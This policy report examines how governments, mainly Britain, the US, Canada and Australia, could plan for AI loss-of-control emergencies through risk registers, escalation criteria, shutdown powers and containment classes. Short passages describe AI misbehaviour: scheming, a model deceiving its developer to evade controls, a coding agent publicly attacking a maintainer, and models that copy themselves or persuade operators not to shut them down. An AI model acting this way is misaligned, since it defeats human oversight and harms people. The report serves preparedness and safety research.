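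The government reasonably replies that it plans for consequences many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, instead of trying to list every danger. Those plans would help in the early days of many AI disasters. But planning for shared consequences is poor preparation for the one task unique to AI, which is finding and stopping the system responsible.

Lack of awareness does not explain the omission either. In 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, said the government needed to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI", according to *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Since autumn 2023 the science department has had a Central AI Risk Function, which works with the AI Security Institute on risks including loss of control. The government may therefore be assessing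 some of these risks outside the register, where emergency planners and the public cannot see any scores.

### Warnings about the method

The House of Lords committee saw part of the classified assessment and concluded that the process was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. It warned that the grid could create false confidence. One witness, Kristen MacAskill, suggested replacing likelihood with capability, so that officials would assess how bad an event could be and how well the country could respond. This would suit AI, because officials can establish whether anyone has the power to shut down a data centre without agreeing on how likely they are to need it.

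The committee also described a scheme by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of it. Renn rates a risk on nine features, including how uncertain it is and whether the damage is reversible, and then sorts risks into classes by how to manage them. One class, "Pandora's box", is for dangers of uncertain likelihood and impact that could do lasting, widespread and irreversible damage. Existential risk from AI fits that description well. The British grid has no separate score for irreversible damage.

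In 2023 Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering published its own review of the method. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and looking more closely at how one failure leads to another. For AI, a wider range would include at least one scenario in which nobody intends harm.

COVID-19 had already shown the danger of relying on one scenario. The 2017 register estimated that pandemic flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, while other emerging diseases, including new coronaviruses, might kill up to 100. By November 2021 the country had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords inquiry that the government had given flu "monomaniacal attention". Officials had rehearsed an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2016, but they continued to base their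 planning on flu. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Britain's flu plan gave it at least some of what it needed against another respiratory virus. But officials may be making a similar mistake if they think of AI mainly as a tool for hackers, since plans for catching human attackers assume that a person is behind the attack.

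The government has accepted some of the criticism. It lengthened the time horizon for accidents and natural hazards, brought in more outside experts and began using several scenarios for some risks, but it kept AI in the chronic category.

### The American alternative

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress instead required estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, along with a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones. The longer period makes a large difference when risk is growing. If the annual risk behind the experts' 3% forecast grows by 5% a year, the chance of extinction is about 0.02% in the first five years but 0.24% in the first thirty, twelve times as high.

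In the resulting RAND assessment, Willis and colleagues judged that AI could make several of the other catastrophes they covered more likely or more severe, and they also considered whether it could disempower humans. A method that starts from existential risk can thus include AI even if no department sponsors it and no past disaster provides data.

The American assessment is repeated only every ten years, which is a very long time for a technology that changes from month to month, and the next one is not due until the 2030s. The Act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it, but these cover catastrophes in general. The British register is much more closely tied to planning, because each entry has an owner and local emergency services use the results. Combining the American time horizon with the British system of owners would suit AI better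 than either country's approach does now.

### Why ministers have little reason to object

A better method would help only if politicians wanted to use it. Toby Harris, the chair of Britain's National Preparedness Commission, told the House of Lords inquiry that a democracy may struggle with risks that ministers expect to fall "not in my term of office". If the experts' 3% forecast is right and the risk is constant, a government could ignore AI extinction for five years with about a 99.8% chance that it would not happen in that time. If it did happen, no voters would be left to hold the government responsible. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman pointed out in evidence that a government that spent heavily on the risk could be accused of waste if nothing happened.

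Governments can neglect even a likely disaster when they have more urgent business. In 2016 a large exercise, Cygnus, showed that Britain was not ready for a severe flu pandemic. Karen Reddin, who took part, told the inquiry that there was a "lack of will" to act on the lessons while the government was busy with leaving the European Union. Pandemic flu was at the top of the risk register, and a government is much less likely to act on a risk that is not on the register at all.

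The benefits also go mostly to other countries. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so more than 99% of the lives it would save by preventing human extinction are abroad. British ministers do not answer to those people. Self-interest could still justify a good deal of effort. A measure that cut the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction risk by a tenth would save about 26,000 British lives on average, counting only people alive today. But Britain may not be able to achieve such a cut alone, and each country has an incentive to let others pay.

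Finally, governments learn most readily from what has already gone wrong. The UK government based its new entry on digital failure partly on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and revised its work on blackouts after Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025. A department might likewise be quicker to add loss of control to the register after an AI disaster that people survived than in response to any forecast.

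## What would a serious plan contain?

A government that put loss of control on its risk register would still need a plan for it. Since 2024, research groups have proposed contents for such a plan, and they largely agree. Somebody watches for warning signs, companies report incidents, and officials decide which incidents are emergencies. A lead body then takes charge, with legal powers to stop the AI system, while other agencies keep essential services running and prepare for recovery. Most of these parts suit disasters that people survive, so a plan's value against an existential risk depends on the measures that work before the disaster.

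### Warning signs and who watches for them

Governments have no agreed list of what to look for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception, the manipulation of vulnerable users, and "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.

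AI companies hold most of the evidence about such behaviour. They test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, but Somani and colleagues report that outsiders check only a limited part of this work. Once people have downloaded and modified an open-weight model, it may not be monitored at all. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that developers and cloud companies keep formal routes for passing warnings upwards, since they are closest to where the risks arise. But a company that reports a danger in its own product risks delay and bad publicity. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call the result "detection asymmetry". Developers see the hazard but have the least incentive to report it, while the authorities who could judge the harm cannot see the event that started it.

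*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early set of proposals for the US government, suggests ways for officials to get their own information about AI risks. A government agency would regularly interview employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and would staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It would also place auditors inside the companies, much as nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants. In one of the paper's scenarios, some employees think their company's new system threatens national security, but they do not know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. A hotline would solve the first problem for the price of a few salaries. Auditors would do more, because they do not depend on employees coming forward, but they need access to secrets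 that companies will be reluctant to share.

### From incident to emergency

The European Union and California already have laws on reporting AI incidents, but most of the duties begin only after someone has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues find that nearly every kind of "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires actual harm. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law's only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

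A government worried about existential risk would need to hear about a danger before it causes harm. Gomez and colleagues set out three conditions that together justify escalating this early: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. Governments already accept this reasoning for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would treat loss of control of a model similarly and require no proof of harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

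Someone then has to decide whether a report describes a problem at one company or a national emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for officials to apply in order. Officials would first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event would then trigger immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. For other incidents, officials would look for a cause shared with earlier cases, then consider how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the incident was a near miss for something worse. They would classify each incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

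The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents, classifying five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The incident chosen to represent loss of control reached only "alert". An AI coding agent had acted on its own to research and publicly attack a software maintainer who rejected its code, and nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

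The ricin case points to a weakness in asking about AI's role first. In the first hours of a real loss of control, officials might see only an unexplained outage. They would need permission to treat an incident as AI-related until they could rule that out. The first criterion allows for different levels of confidence, so it could provide this permission if officials accepted a low level. Ten cases, scored by the people who designed the criteria, are too few to show how often the method would miss an emergency.

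A warning system built for sudden events would miss a slow loss of human influence. Gomez and colleagues call such problems "standing conditions" and suggest handling them the way banks handle fraud. Banks always have some fraud, so they set a tolerance and react when losses exceed it. Some of the data for AI already exist. Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. That figure covers individual users, not control of the economy. A government could set similar tolerances for the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of official decisions that no person reviews, but it would have to do so before the trend became normal.

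### A lead body with legal powers

An escaped AI system could concern the ministries for technology, the interior, defence and energy at once. Wasil and colleagues recommend a standing AI emergency preparedness unit that would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), an October 2025 outline for response planning by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND also concentrates on institutions and governance. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance and check which contacts they already have with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite Chatham House research showing that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19,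 though it would have been better to have them beforehand.

Naming a lead takes almost no resources, but governments do not always do it. In February 2026 a British minister was asked in writing which mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control of AI. The answer (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) describes research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for outside projects on making AI systems follow human goals, but does not mention a coordinating mechanism.

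A lead body without legal powers can only ask for help. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which makes 34 proposals for a British AI bill. The centre wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do in a crisis and restrict access to their models. Its director of AI policy, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that without new law the government might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything", when it needed action "perhaps within hours". The powers are part of a wider framework that the centre modelled on Britain's approach to biological security. Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* lists the framework's four aims as anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to threats.

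The power to inspect is at least as important as the power to halt, because officials who cannot see a company's test results will struggle to justify stopping its work. A halt must also be technically possible. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a US bill that would make large developers maintain the technical means to shut their models down. A proposed British amendment would require data centre operators to be similarly prepared and let them challenge shutdown decisions in the High Court, TechRound reports. Court review is a useful check on abuse, and it need not delay a shutdown if judges hear the challenge afterwards.

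### Containment and its side effects

Containment means stopping a system from acting and spreading. Somani and colleagues call for rapid, flexible measures and warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough. Gruetzemacher argues that the right measures depend on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

An accidental loss of control could occur if, for example, many AI systems reacted to one another so quickly that people could not intervene, as in a stock market flash crash. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically disconnect systems when some measurement passes a limit, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash or the systems that shut down an overheating reactor. They should fail safe, so that a broken circuit breaker leaves the systems disconnected. In an adversarial loss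 of control, the AI adapts to whatever the responders do. Gruetzemacher recommends that officials respond with increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from a higher level of government, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 means emergency shutdowns of power and industrial production, which could harm billions of people by cutting off medical care, food or water. The threshold for using each class should roughly match the damage it would do.

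Circuit breakers are the easiest part to start on, because operators of markets, reactors and power grids already use them. Telling an accident from an adversary is harder, and Gruetzemacher leaves that problem to future work. If responders mistook an attack by a hostile system for an accident, a quick reset would give the system its connections back. Responders also have to remove the threat before they restore services, or the emergency will resume.

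The harsher measures would interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so a containment plan needs to cover how people would live without the networks it would cut. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines and backup power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. Such preparation would save lives during a shutdown, and could make leaders more willing to order one in time because they would know the country could get through it.

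Communicating with the public is harder than in a flood or a pandemic, because a government that cuts the networks also loses most of its ways to explain why. It would need broadcast radio or another channel that works without the internet, and instructions written in advance. People would also need a way to check that a message is genuine, since AI can imitate an official's voice. Officials should expect to speak before they know what the system is doing, and should say so, because false reassurance would make people less likely to follow the next instruction.

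Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers during recovery in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. A good recovery would be fast and would leave humanity able to change course later. A recovery that restored electricity but left emergency powers permanently with a few people could turn a survivable disaster into an existential one.

### Choosing capabilities without forecasts

No government can afford every measure for every imaginable AI disaster. Capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, lets governments choose among measures without first agreeing on probabilities. Planners write many different scenarios and work out what the state would need to be able to do in each. They then invest in the capabilities that are useful in many scenarios or indispensable in the worst ones. Mengesha and colleagues have adapted the method to AI.

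One planning effort began with a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each class has three features. For loss of control, they are whether the AI is concentrated in a few places or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Each feature has two possible values, so there are eight combinations per class and 32 in all, four more than the library contains. Working through the combinations stops planners from filling the library with the disaster they already have in mind. A set of 15 US government planning scenarios from the 2000s shows this danger, because 12 of them were about terrorism.

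Each capability in the method pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "compute", for instance, together mean that a government can cut off a system's computing power. There are 65 such pairs. Raters judge each one against each scenario, starting with three yes-or-no questions that the researchers call gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
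- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically take its place?

They then give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (*E*) runs from negligible to major. Externalities (*X*) measure the harm done by using the capability, from the money and effort spent up to severe damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk. Each scenario also has a severity (*S*), where 1 is a national disaster, 2 a global catastrophe and 3 an existential one.

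A government picks a decision rule that fits its priorities, then calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies that rule. Mengesha and colleagues compare five such rules.

| Decision rule | When a capability counts | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 | Measures that help without backfiring |
| Decisive only | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 | Measures that change the course of the crisis |
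| Do no harm | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 | Measures that cost only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, *E* ≥ 2 | Measures with no substitute |
| Worst case | Necessary, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 | Measures with no substitute in an existential disaster |

Most of the rules produced similar rankings in a pilot, with mobilising institutions at or near the top, but the choice of rule can still matter a great deal. Under "decisive only", the share for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04 (about one of the 28 scenarios), while the share for containing a deployed model rose to 0.32 (about nine). Coordination helps in nearly every crisis but seldom ends one. If most rules also produce similar rankings beyond the pilot, a government could start work before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept.

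The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the team rated each at most twice. The raters judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If that is right, a government with most of the capabilities might still have little protection. If each of 12 indispensable capabilities had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would work is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

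The pilot is so small that it proves very little about any of this. The researchers who rated the capabilities also wrote the method and chose the scenarios, and when several scenarios fitted one combination, they used the most severe. "Up to 12 of 13" describes the most demanding cases rather than typical ones, and nobody knows how the 52 unrated capabilities would score. When no state has ever used a power against an AI system, judging whether a response would fail without it is guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this and treat their rankings as tentative.

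The method still has an advantage over a single likelihood score, because someone who disputes a rating can see which scenario and which judgement produced it. It does not eliminate probabilities, because counting all scenarios equally gives more weight to the kinds of disaster most common in the library. It also does not specify when a government should use its capabilities, so a plan would still need escalation criteria like those of Gomez and colleagues.

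### A model outside its developer's control

Suppose that late on a Friday an engineer at an AI company finds a copy of an unreleased model running on a cloud account that nobody at the company controls. The copy has hurt no one, nobody knows its purpose, and the computers it runs on are in another country.

The engineer or someone at the cloud company is most likely to notice. A government will hear about it that night only if a law or company rule requires a call and the engineer knows the number. If only incidents that cause harm must be reported, managers could lawfully spend the weekend investigating in private.

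With a good plan, the call reaches a duty officer at the lead body within the first hour. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, loss of developer control is enough to escalate, so the officer does not have to work out what the model intends. Government specialists confirm with the developer that the model belongs to the company and find out what the model can do. The officer alerts the responsible minister and the equivalent body in the country where the computers are.

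The cloud company may well suspend the account when asked. But it may refuse, suspending the account may also cut off innocent customers, or the developer may insist that nothing is wrong. In those cases, officials would need the legal authority to order the company to preserve its records, hand over information and disconnect the machines. An order from the developer's country may have no force abroad, so the foreign government needs the same authority and an official available at any hour to use it.

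How quickly a government can shut down a model depends mostly on who has to approve it. If four offices must approve the shutdown in turn and each takes three hours, the model runs for another twelve hours. A law could instead require more senior approval for more disruptive actions. The duty officer might be able to disconnect one account or building at once, subject to court review within days. Shutting down a cloud region would need a minister's approval, and cutting national networks would need the head of government's. Gruetzemacher suggests that plans may also need a default for when nobody can reach the people in charge. That would save time, but it would also be the easiest provision to trigger by mistake.

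Once the copy is offline, the lead body still has to find out whether there are others and decide what to tell the public and whether the developer may keep running the original. Officials will learn how long this takes only by practising, which is why Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a "robot insurgency".

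### When control is impossible to regain

That example assumes that somebody can still switch the computers off. Bengio and colleagues describe two severe cases, one in which regaining control is "extremely costly" and one in which it is impossible, and Gruetzemacher builds a framework on the difference. A government needs plans for containment and recovery in the first case, but those plans are useless in the second, which can only be prevented and is an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

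Officials may not know which kind of case they are facing until it is too late to matter. An incident could also change from one kind to the other as the system gains money, computers or human helpers. A company might lose some revenue from a shutdown in the first hour, but a shutdown in the second month might leave a whole country without electricity and still fail. Vermeer, who examined the technical options for RAND in 2025, concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a hostile AI that has spread around the world.

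Waiting also leaves leaders with a choice they are unlikely to be able to make. Suppose a worldwide Class 2 shutdown would kill 100 million people, an invented figure, and would certainly stop an AI system that might otherwise kill all eight billion. Counting only people alive now, the shutdown would save lives on average if the chance of extinction were above about 1%. That threshold would rise to about 11% if the shutdown had only a one-in-ten chance of working. No head of government is likely to accept 100 million deaths to avert a few per cent chance of extinction, and many people would think it wrong to do so. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before such a step, but doubts that anyone could get it quickly. The most drastic containment measures are therefore a poor basis for a plan. Stopping a single model early requires much less certainty, because a false alarm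 would do much less harm.

Gruetzemacher proposes making the impossible cases rarer. Engineers could build power stations with a physical off switch that no hacker can reach, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Governments could monitor the equipment for making pathogens. Even a superintelligent system, one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could not break physical or mathematical limits. Gruetzemacher considers such measures more politically practical than slowing AI development, and some would be worth having against human saboteurs too.

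These measures would be difficult to rely on as a main defence. Engineers would have to find the important weaknesses before a more capable AI system did, then persuade owners around the world to pay for repairs. A physical switch doesn't help if the AI persuades its operator not to use it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that persuasion remains a weakness and that it is unclear which organisation could manage such a large effort. The approach is a reasonable second line of defence, but it would take years to build, and nobody could be sure that it was complete.

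That leaves prevention and early halting. AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, promises to take a stated measure if a stated danger or ability appears. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the state's role in these commitments is unspecified, so it is unclear who would check whether a model has crossed the threshold and who would make the company stop. A plan for existential risk would have to settle both questions before the test results came in. By contrast, Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". That compromise is unwise if one of those models could cause a disaster the country can't recover from. For lesser disasters it is sensible, and it may be all that a country with few AI companies can get.

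An early halt would also have to cover unreleased systems. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the danger arises inside a company that is using a new system to speed up its own AI research. The company doubts its safeguards but fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. A power to withdraw models from the public would not help in that case. Officials would need the right to inspect an unreleased system and to stop its use based on test results, even if the company objected and had not yet harmed anyone.

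## What do national AI strategies around the world say about it?

National AI strategies deal mostly with growth, skills and public trust, and give little space to catastrophic risk. Researchers who compare dozens of strategies have not counted how often they mention it, so it is hard to say exactly how little. Neither Canada's current strategy nor the safety chapter of Australia's mentions extinction or loss of control. Australia has since gone further than its strategy, after a foreign company's AI agent got into a government system.

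### Studies that compare many strategies

The *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues at George Mason University, 2023) has the largest collection of documents, with 213 from 54 countries. It analyses them by topic modelling, in which an algorithm finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The researchers choose the number of groups in advance and then name each one. Across all the documents, the five main topics were data governance, education, the economy, contracts and transport.

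Catastrophic risk was not one of the five main topics, but the method was very unlikely to find it. With so few topics, it detects only subjects that fill many pages, so a government could write a paragraph on human extinction without affecting the result. The Stimson Center, the think tank that co-published the work, calls national plans "performative" because governments write them partly for an international audience. In the report's foreword, David Bray warned that it is risky to assume AI wants what people want, but governments evidently had not written enough about this concern for it to become a main topic.

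*A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) recorded which subjects each of 34 strategies discussed, then sorted the countries into high, medium and low groups on six aspects, such as data management and AI governance. "Risks" was one of six components of governance, along with subjects such as intellectual property. A strategy could therefore get the same credit for discussing biased hiring software as for discussing extinction. Australia was in a group that covered risks, while Canada and Japan were in one that covered only regulation. A high score did not prove commitment, since Denford and colleagues suspected that members of the top governance group, which included China and Russia, might not fully intend to follow their own policies.

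The most recent worldwide comparison is *How countries write their AI futures*, by Antoine and Chalmers, published in LSE Business Review in May 2026. They scored the latest flagship strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They based the scores on the meaning of the text rather than particular keywords, then grouped countries with similar profiles. France, Germany and South Korea are in a group that leans towards ethics and regulation. India, Japan, Singapore and China are in a group that stresses the economy and public services. Brazil, Australia and the United States are in a growth-oriented group.

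None of the eight themes is about catastrophe or even safety. A warning about extinction would presumably raise a strategy's score for ethics or regulation, as a paragraph on privacy would. The grouping therefore doesn't show whether officials in Germany, which is in the ethics group, or Japan, which is not, have thought about losing control of AI. A country's placement also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the American plan of 2025 and say that legislative recommendations from March 2026 would place the United States differently.

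Three teams each examined between 34 and 56 countries, and none coded catastrophic risk as a separate category, probably because the strategies contained little about it and because the researchers were interested in economic and regulatory models. Anyone who claims that no national strategy takes extinction seriously is generalising from a handful of documents.

Leiss and Smith, who want governments to ban superintelligent AI, started from the risk of extinction when they classified every G20 member's AI rules on six dimensions for their forthcoming book, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*. They found that all the members treat AI as a product, service or infrastructure under human direction rather than as an actor with its own goals. They also found that all rely on external monitoring, audits and enforcement, and that none requires developers to build systems that accept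 correction.

This result deserves limited weight. The categories come from a theory that the two advocates developed, and the data date from early 2025. A government also doesn't have to regard AI as an actor to prepare for losing control of it. Nuclear regulators, for example, treat a reactor as equipment and can still order its operator to shut it down.

### Africa's strategies and speeches

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) is the study that comes closest to coding existential risk. Iluobe and Selvan read the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated each strategy's tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and institutional detail. Within safety, they distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from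 "structural" ones, which include concentration of power, the weakening of human oversight and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

All 14 strategies got the top rating for their emphasis on development. Ratings for safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
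| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

A high rating here mostly means that a strategy addresses proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories. Kenya's deals with job losses, the power of online platforms and "data colonialism" (the extraction of a country's data by foreign companies). Iluobe and Selvan found structural risks largely absent from both strategies and speeches, and judged that Morocco had stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country.

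The study does not report how many documents mention a structural risk, and its category is wider than existential risk because it also includes dependence on foreign technology. If the wider category is nearly empty, the narrower one must be too. The sample also consists of the governments most engaged with AI, because most African states have no AI strategy.

Ethiopia's AI strategy is rated medium-high for safety, but its leaders' public statements are rated low. In 2026 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan add that the safety language in African strategies probably goes beyond what the institutions behind it can carry out.

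### What Canada and Australia wrote

Canada and Australia are a fairer test of whether a strategy will mention the risk, because both are rich countries whose governments fund an AI safety institute. Canada also has a model developer, Cohere, which the government counts among a handful of frontier companies worldwide. Neither the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026 as "AI for All", nor the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of its plan, contains the words "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "loss of control" or "superintelligence". The table lists the passages that come closest to mentioning the risk.

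| Country | Passage | What the government wrote | Action promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Review of the country's position | Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity | AI training for the public |
| Canada | Pillar 1, on protecting Canadians | AI risks are emerging and someone must track them | $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Pillar 1 | Advanced AI brings cyber and national security threats | Work with frontier companies and other countries |
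| Canada | Pillar 5, on Canadian companies | Canadian safety research could produce world-leading solutions | Support for models built with safety at their core |
| Australia | Action 7, on harms | The Home Affairs department and security agencies will work against AI's most serious risks | A multiagency group on synthetic biology and AI |
| Australia | Action 7 | AI is likely to create "new and unknown threats" | Use of the existing crisis framework, and a review of how AI fits into it |
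| Australia | Action 9, on global norms | Artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, is a future prospect | Cooperation between security agencies and foreign partners |

The Canadian poll result is the only passage in either document about a threat to humanity, and it reports public opinion. The Government of Canada presents it as part of a problem of low trust and low literacy, and wants to raise both so that more people will use AI. Training can correct misunderstandings, but some people who understand AI very well have the same fear. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the strategy celebrates as founders of the field, have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, but the strategy does not mention their warnings.

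Canada's strategy describes Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that can oversee other AI systems. The government says this work puts Canada at the centre of efforts to keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests". That wording suggests AI might stop being aligned with human interests, but the strategy doesn't require the government to do anything about this possibility beyond supporting research.

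The word "control" appears often in Canada's strategy and refers to Canadians' control over data, computers and companies. The government mainly fears that a foreign state or supplier might restrict or withdraw a service Canada depends on. Some of the remedies could still help in an AI emergency. The government is finalising partnerships that propose 850 megawatts of Canadian-governed computing capacity by 2030. Officials would find it easier to disconnect a dangerous system from a data centre in Canada than from one abroad, although the strategy gives nobody the power to order a disconnection.

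The safety institute's $50 million is for tracking risks, research and evaluating models, which could lead to a proper assessment of loss of control. The strategy includes more than C$2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026), so the institute's share is at most 2.5%. The government gives the same amount to a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI, and $700 million to affordable computing for smaller businesses.

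*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) independently supports this reading. It codes Canada's "AI for All" strategy into 20 policies and nine challenges to study how adults with different skills might receive it. The challenges include public trust, AI literacy, unequal access, privacy and online harms. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) calls the document light on timelines and details, so its vagueness extends well beyond extinction. The government promises to keep updating the strategy, so it could add the risk later.

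On the six tests, Canada has money for work that could assess the danger, but its strategy does not name the danger, make anyone responsible for it, create powers to deal with it or commit the government to rehearsing a response.

### Australia's plan and its crisis framework

The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) includes a routine legal disclaimer that it "does not indicate commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action". Though routine, the disclaimer fairly describes how weakly a strategy binds a government. The plan is also separate from the AI work of Australia's defence, intelligence and police agencies, so it may understate what the country is doing.

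Under Australia's national AI plan, each regulator stays responsible for AI harms in its own field, while a new AI Safety Institute tests models, shares what it learns and advises the regulators. The institute has A$29.9 million in funding, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). This division works well for AI in medical devices, which the medicines regulator already oversees, but less well for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, because no regulator's field obviously covers that. Britain's risk register has the same difficulty with dangers that span several departments.

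For a major AI incident, the plan relies on the *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) maintains. The framework defines a crisis as an event that needs an immediate national response to potential or actual harm. A crisis may be natural, human-induced or "technology-caused". An uncontrolled AI system could therefore qualify before it hurt anyone, whereas most incident-reporting laws apply only after harm has occurred.

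The framework is weak on who would take charge in an AI emergency. It designates a lead minister and a coordinating agency for each listed hazard, but AI is not listed. For unlisted hazards, PM&C and the national emergency agency choose a coordinator according to where the impacts mainly fall. This rule is sensible for an unusual disaster already under way, but it gives officials little help in the hours before an escaped model has had any impacts, when it would be easiest to stop. Version 4.1 of the framework, from September 2025, made only minor administrative updates.

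The closest listed hazard is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as an unwanted event that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The cyber security minister leads the response, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it, and officials follow an existing cyber response plan.

### The case for a separate AI crisis plan

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the Australian charity Good Ancestors, argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that many AI emergencies don't belong in the cyber category. If a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon, nobody has breached a computer system. If a model evades its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from what the model does, and there may be no intruder to expel. Officials who treated either case as a cyber incident would be unsure who was in charge,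 call the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions.

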